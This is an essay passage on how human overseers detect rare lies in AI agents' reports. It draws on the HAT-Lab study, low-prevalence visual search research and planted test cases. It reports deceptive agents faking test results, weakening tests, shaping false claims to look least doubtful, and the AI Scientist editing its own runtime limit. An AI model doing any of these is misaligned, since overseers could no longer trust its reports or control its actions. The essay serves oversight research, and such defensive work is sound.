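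Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of checking. But a German word in an English letter also looks odd, while an inflated fare looks like any other fare, so the easy tasks may have contained better triggers. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 20 people per task.

Some users found the warnings reassuring. Among people who noticed no attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported a larger rise in trust than those who had seen only the notice. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". It's reasonable to feel safer with an alert, but dangerous if the alert misses most attacks.

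Li and colleagues also propose HAT-Lab as a training exercise in which people can safely encounter a deceptive agent and learn from it. They report that over 90% of users said they would be more cautious in future. This figure covers only people who had noticed an attack and had received one of the two stronger warnings, although the paper's introduction attributes it to "deceived users". It therefore excludes most participants, including those who noticed nothing and presumably need the training most.

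The figure also rests on one question at the end of the study, and nobody checked what participants did once they were back at work. Such answers may be unreliable, since participants who said beforehand that they often checked an AI's output noticed no more attacks than the others. Because HAT-Lab included no honest agents, it also can't show whether people who become more cautious start rejecting good work.

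### Why rare lies are easy to miss

A warning has to keep working while the reviewer reads hundreds of honest reports. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. People miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

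Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in normal work than in the special session.

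People seem to miss rare targets mainly because of response bias. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average shift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest instead that people's attention drifts when there is seldom anything to find.

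When targets are rare, it makes sense to demand more evidence before flagging one, unless a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with cancer and may do with a lying agent. A warning lowers the amount of evidence a reviewer needs to flag a report, but each honest report she reads afterwards raises it again.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward finding nothing when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that nothing was there. An engineer gets similar feedback whenever she merges a change and nothing breaks. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead widen their idea of the rare category as examples become less common. An overseer who never learns which reports were true might similarly begin to count honest mistakes as lies.

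Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they have not yet looked at. Asking people which item looked *most* like the target, instead of whether a target was there, did remove the effect. But this method produces a suspect every time, and the effect returned when other researchers then asked whether the suspect really was a target.

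A reviewer of reports may be able to avoid that second problem. She could pick the report she doubts most each day and check it against the logs, so that the final decision depends on records rather than on how readily she calls a report a lie.

### Planting known cases

Airports use a more direct method. Their software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this. A screener who spots an added image learns at once that it was a test, and managers can see whose detection rate is falling.

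Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among letter Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T more often, and showed the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without making more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible target letters, planting raised the share of targets found from 69% to 74%. Planting helped even without feedback, apparently because it made targets seem more common.

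Several things limit what this can do for an overseer:

- **The planted cases have to resemble the real ones.** When students looked for two letters and the researchers planted only one, they got no better at finding the other. A company that planted only false claims about tests might leave its reviewers just as likely to miss an agent that copies a password file.
- **False alarms may rise with harder material.** Becker and colleagues' students almost never mistook an L for a T. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both hits and false alarms. Honest and false reports are surely harder to tell apart than Ts and Ls.
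- **It may take many planted cases.** In the first experiment, planting a T in every added display raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the example of 1,000 reports, a company would have to write about 327 false ones. A smaller number might help a little, but the radiologists in the hospital study missed many cancers even though the researchers were planting them.

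The evidence from airports is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are secret. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that the planted images sometimes look unrealistic, which could weaken the method. Lies written by a company's security team may likewise look different from those an agent would tell.

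Planting a few cases is still a good way to measure reviewers, even if it doesn't make them more alert. A company that plants both false reports and reports it knows to be honest, as the hospital study did with mammograms, learns its reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate. Without planted cases, it would know only about the lies that somebody eventually discovered.

### Being suspicious for a reason

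Levine's theory suggests that overseers could trust most messages and become suspicious when they have a reason, instead of distrusting messages in general. This can be worthwhile because a check is justified only when the expected harm from a false report exceeds the effort of checking. If five reports in 1,000 are deceptive and each lie wastes ten hours, even a perfect check is worth at most three minutes per report. But if a contradiction in one report raises the chance of deception to 10%, checking that report is worth up to an hour. If a lie would waste 200 hours, every report is worth up to an hour of checking, even without a contradiction.

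In his 2022 essay on interviewing, Levine advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner and listen to the content. They should investigate first, so that they know what to ask, and then ask questions whose answers they can check. They should also revisit their judgement as new evidence comes in, because a story that seemed plausible at first may not fit what they learn later. He distinguishes checking details from counting them. An agent's statement that "all 212 tests passed in 41 seconds" is precise, but the precision is no reason to believe it until someone has checked the test results.

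Suppose a coding agent says it fixed a login bug and all tests passed. If the engineer follows this advice, her job is fairly short. Before reading the report, she finds out how the bug appeared and which tests existed. She then runs the tests herself on a copy that the agent can't change. They might pass because the agent deleted or weakened some of them, so she compares them with the earlier versions. Finally, she tries to log in the same way the customer did when the login failed.

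Software can do most of this for every report, regardless of the engineer's mood. Suppose the automatic checks expose three of the five lies and wrongly flag 1% of the honest reports because some tests fail at random. She would investigate 13 reports instead of the 172 she flagged after the warning, and would catch the same number of lies.

Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute. Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own steps is often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They prefer quick checks that a specialist chooses in advance. In the fruit-fly laboratory, one task was to work out when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the movements of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the lines didn't alternate, he knew something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But if the agent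 confused two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, every label would be off by one frame and the plot would still look right.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers some evidence that an overseer misses many errors if it checks only the most doubtful claims. In it, a Claude model checked drafts about companies' accounts against the original statements. With one lookup per draft, the model caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as it would have caught by choosing a line at random. The first lookup helped most, but the model caught 48% of the errors with three lookups and needed all nine to catch every one.

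These were errors in figures, and the reviewer was a machine. A deceptive agent could do worse damage to this strategy by making its false claim look the least doubtful. It could also exploit habits like that of the HAT-Lab participant who "only checked the first few things" and trusted the agent after that. So it makes sense to check a few reports at random as well. Random checks also show roughly how common false reports are. If 200 reliable checks find no false reports, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

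### Can news of an incident act as a trigger?

Overseers may also become suspicious because of something they read, such as news of the incidents involving AI agents in the summer of 2026. Such news is more like a general warning than a contradiction in a particular report, because an engineer learns from it that agents can misbehave but not whether hers has. On Street's account, the engineer would rely on it most when she has no better evidence.

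HAT-Lab gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge might help. Before the tasks, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever "heard of or experienced" problems with AI systems. Those who said yes trusted AI less than the rest (3.65 versus 4.30 on a five-point scale) and said they checked its output more often. People who answered "yes" or "not sure" noticed 9.5% of the attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who answered "no". If hearing about problems caused the difference, it nearly doubled detection but still left more than nine in ten attacks unnoticed. It may not have been the cause, since people who follow news about AI probably differ from others in several ways, and the question doesn't separate reading about a problem from experiencing one.

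A survey showing that trust fell after the summer's incidents would therefore leave the main question open, because people can tell a pollster that they trust AI less and still approve whatever their agent proposes. A better test would compare what the same overseers checked, and how many honest reports they rejected, before and after the news.

How people interpret an incident also matters. Passi and Singh describe an older case, from 2024, in which Sakana AI was testing a system called the AI Scientist. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An edit like this leaves evidence, so a reviewer who compares the code with an earlier version can find it weeks later without having suspected anything.

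If nobody had looked, the agent's edit might have gone unnoticed, but that would not prove that the agent had lied successfully. An engineer who read about such a case would do better to check what her own agent changed than to read its reports more sceptically.
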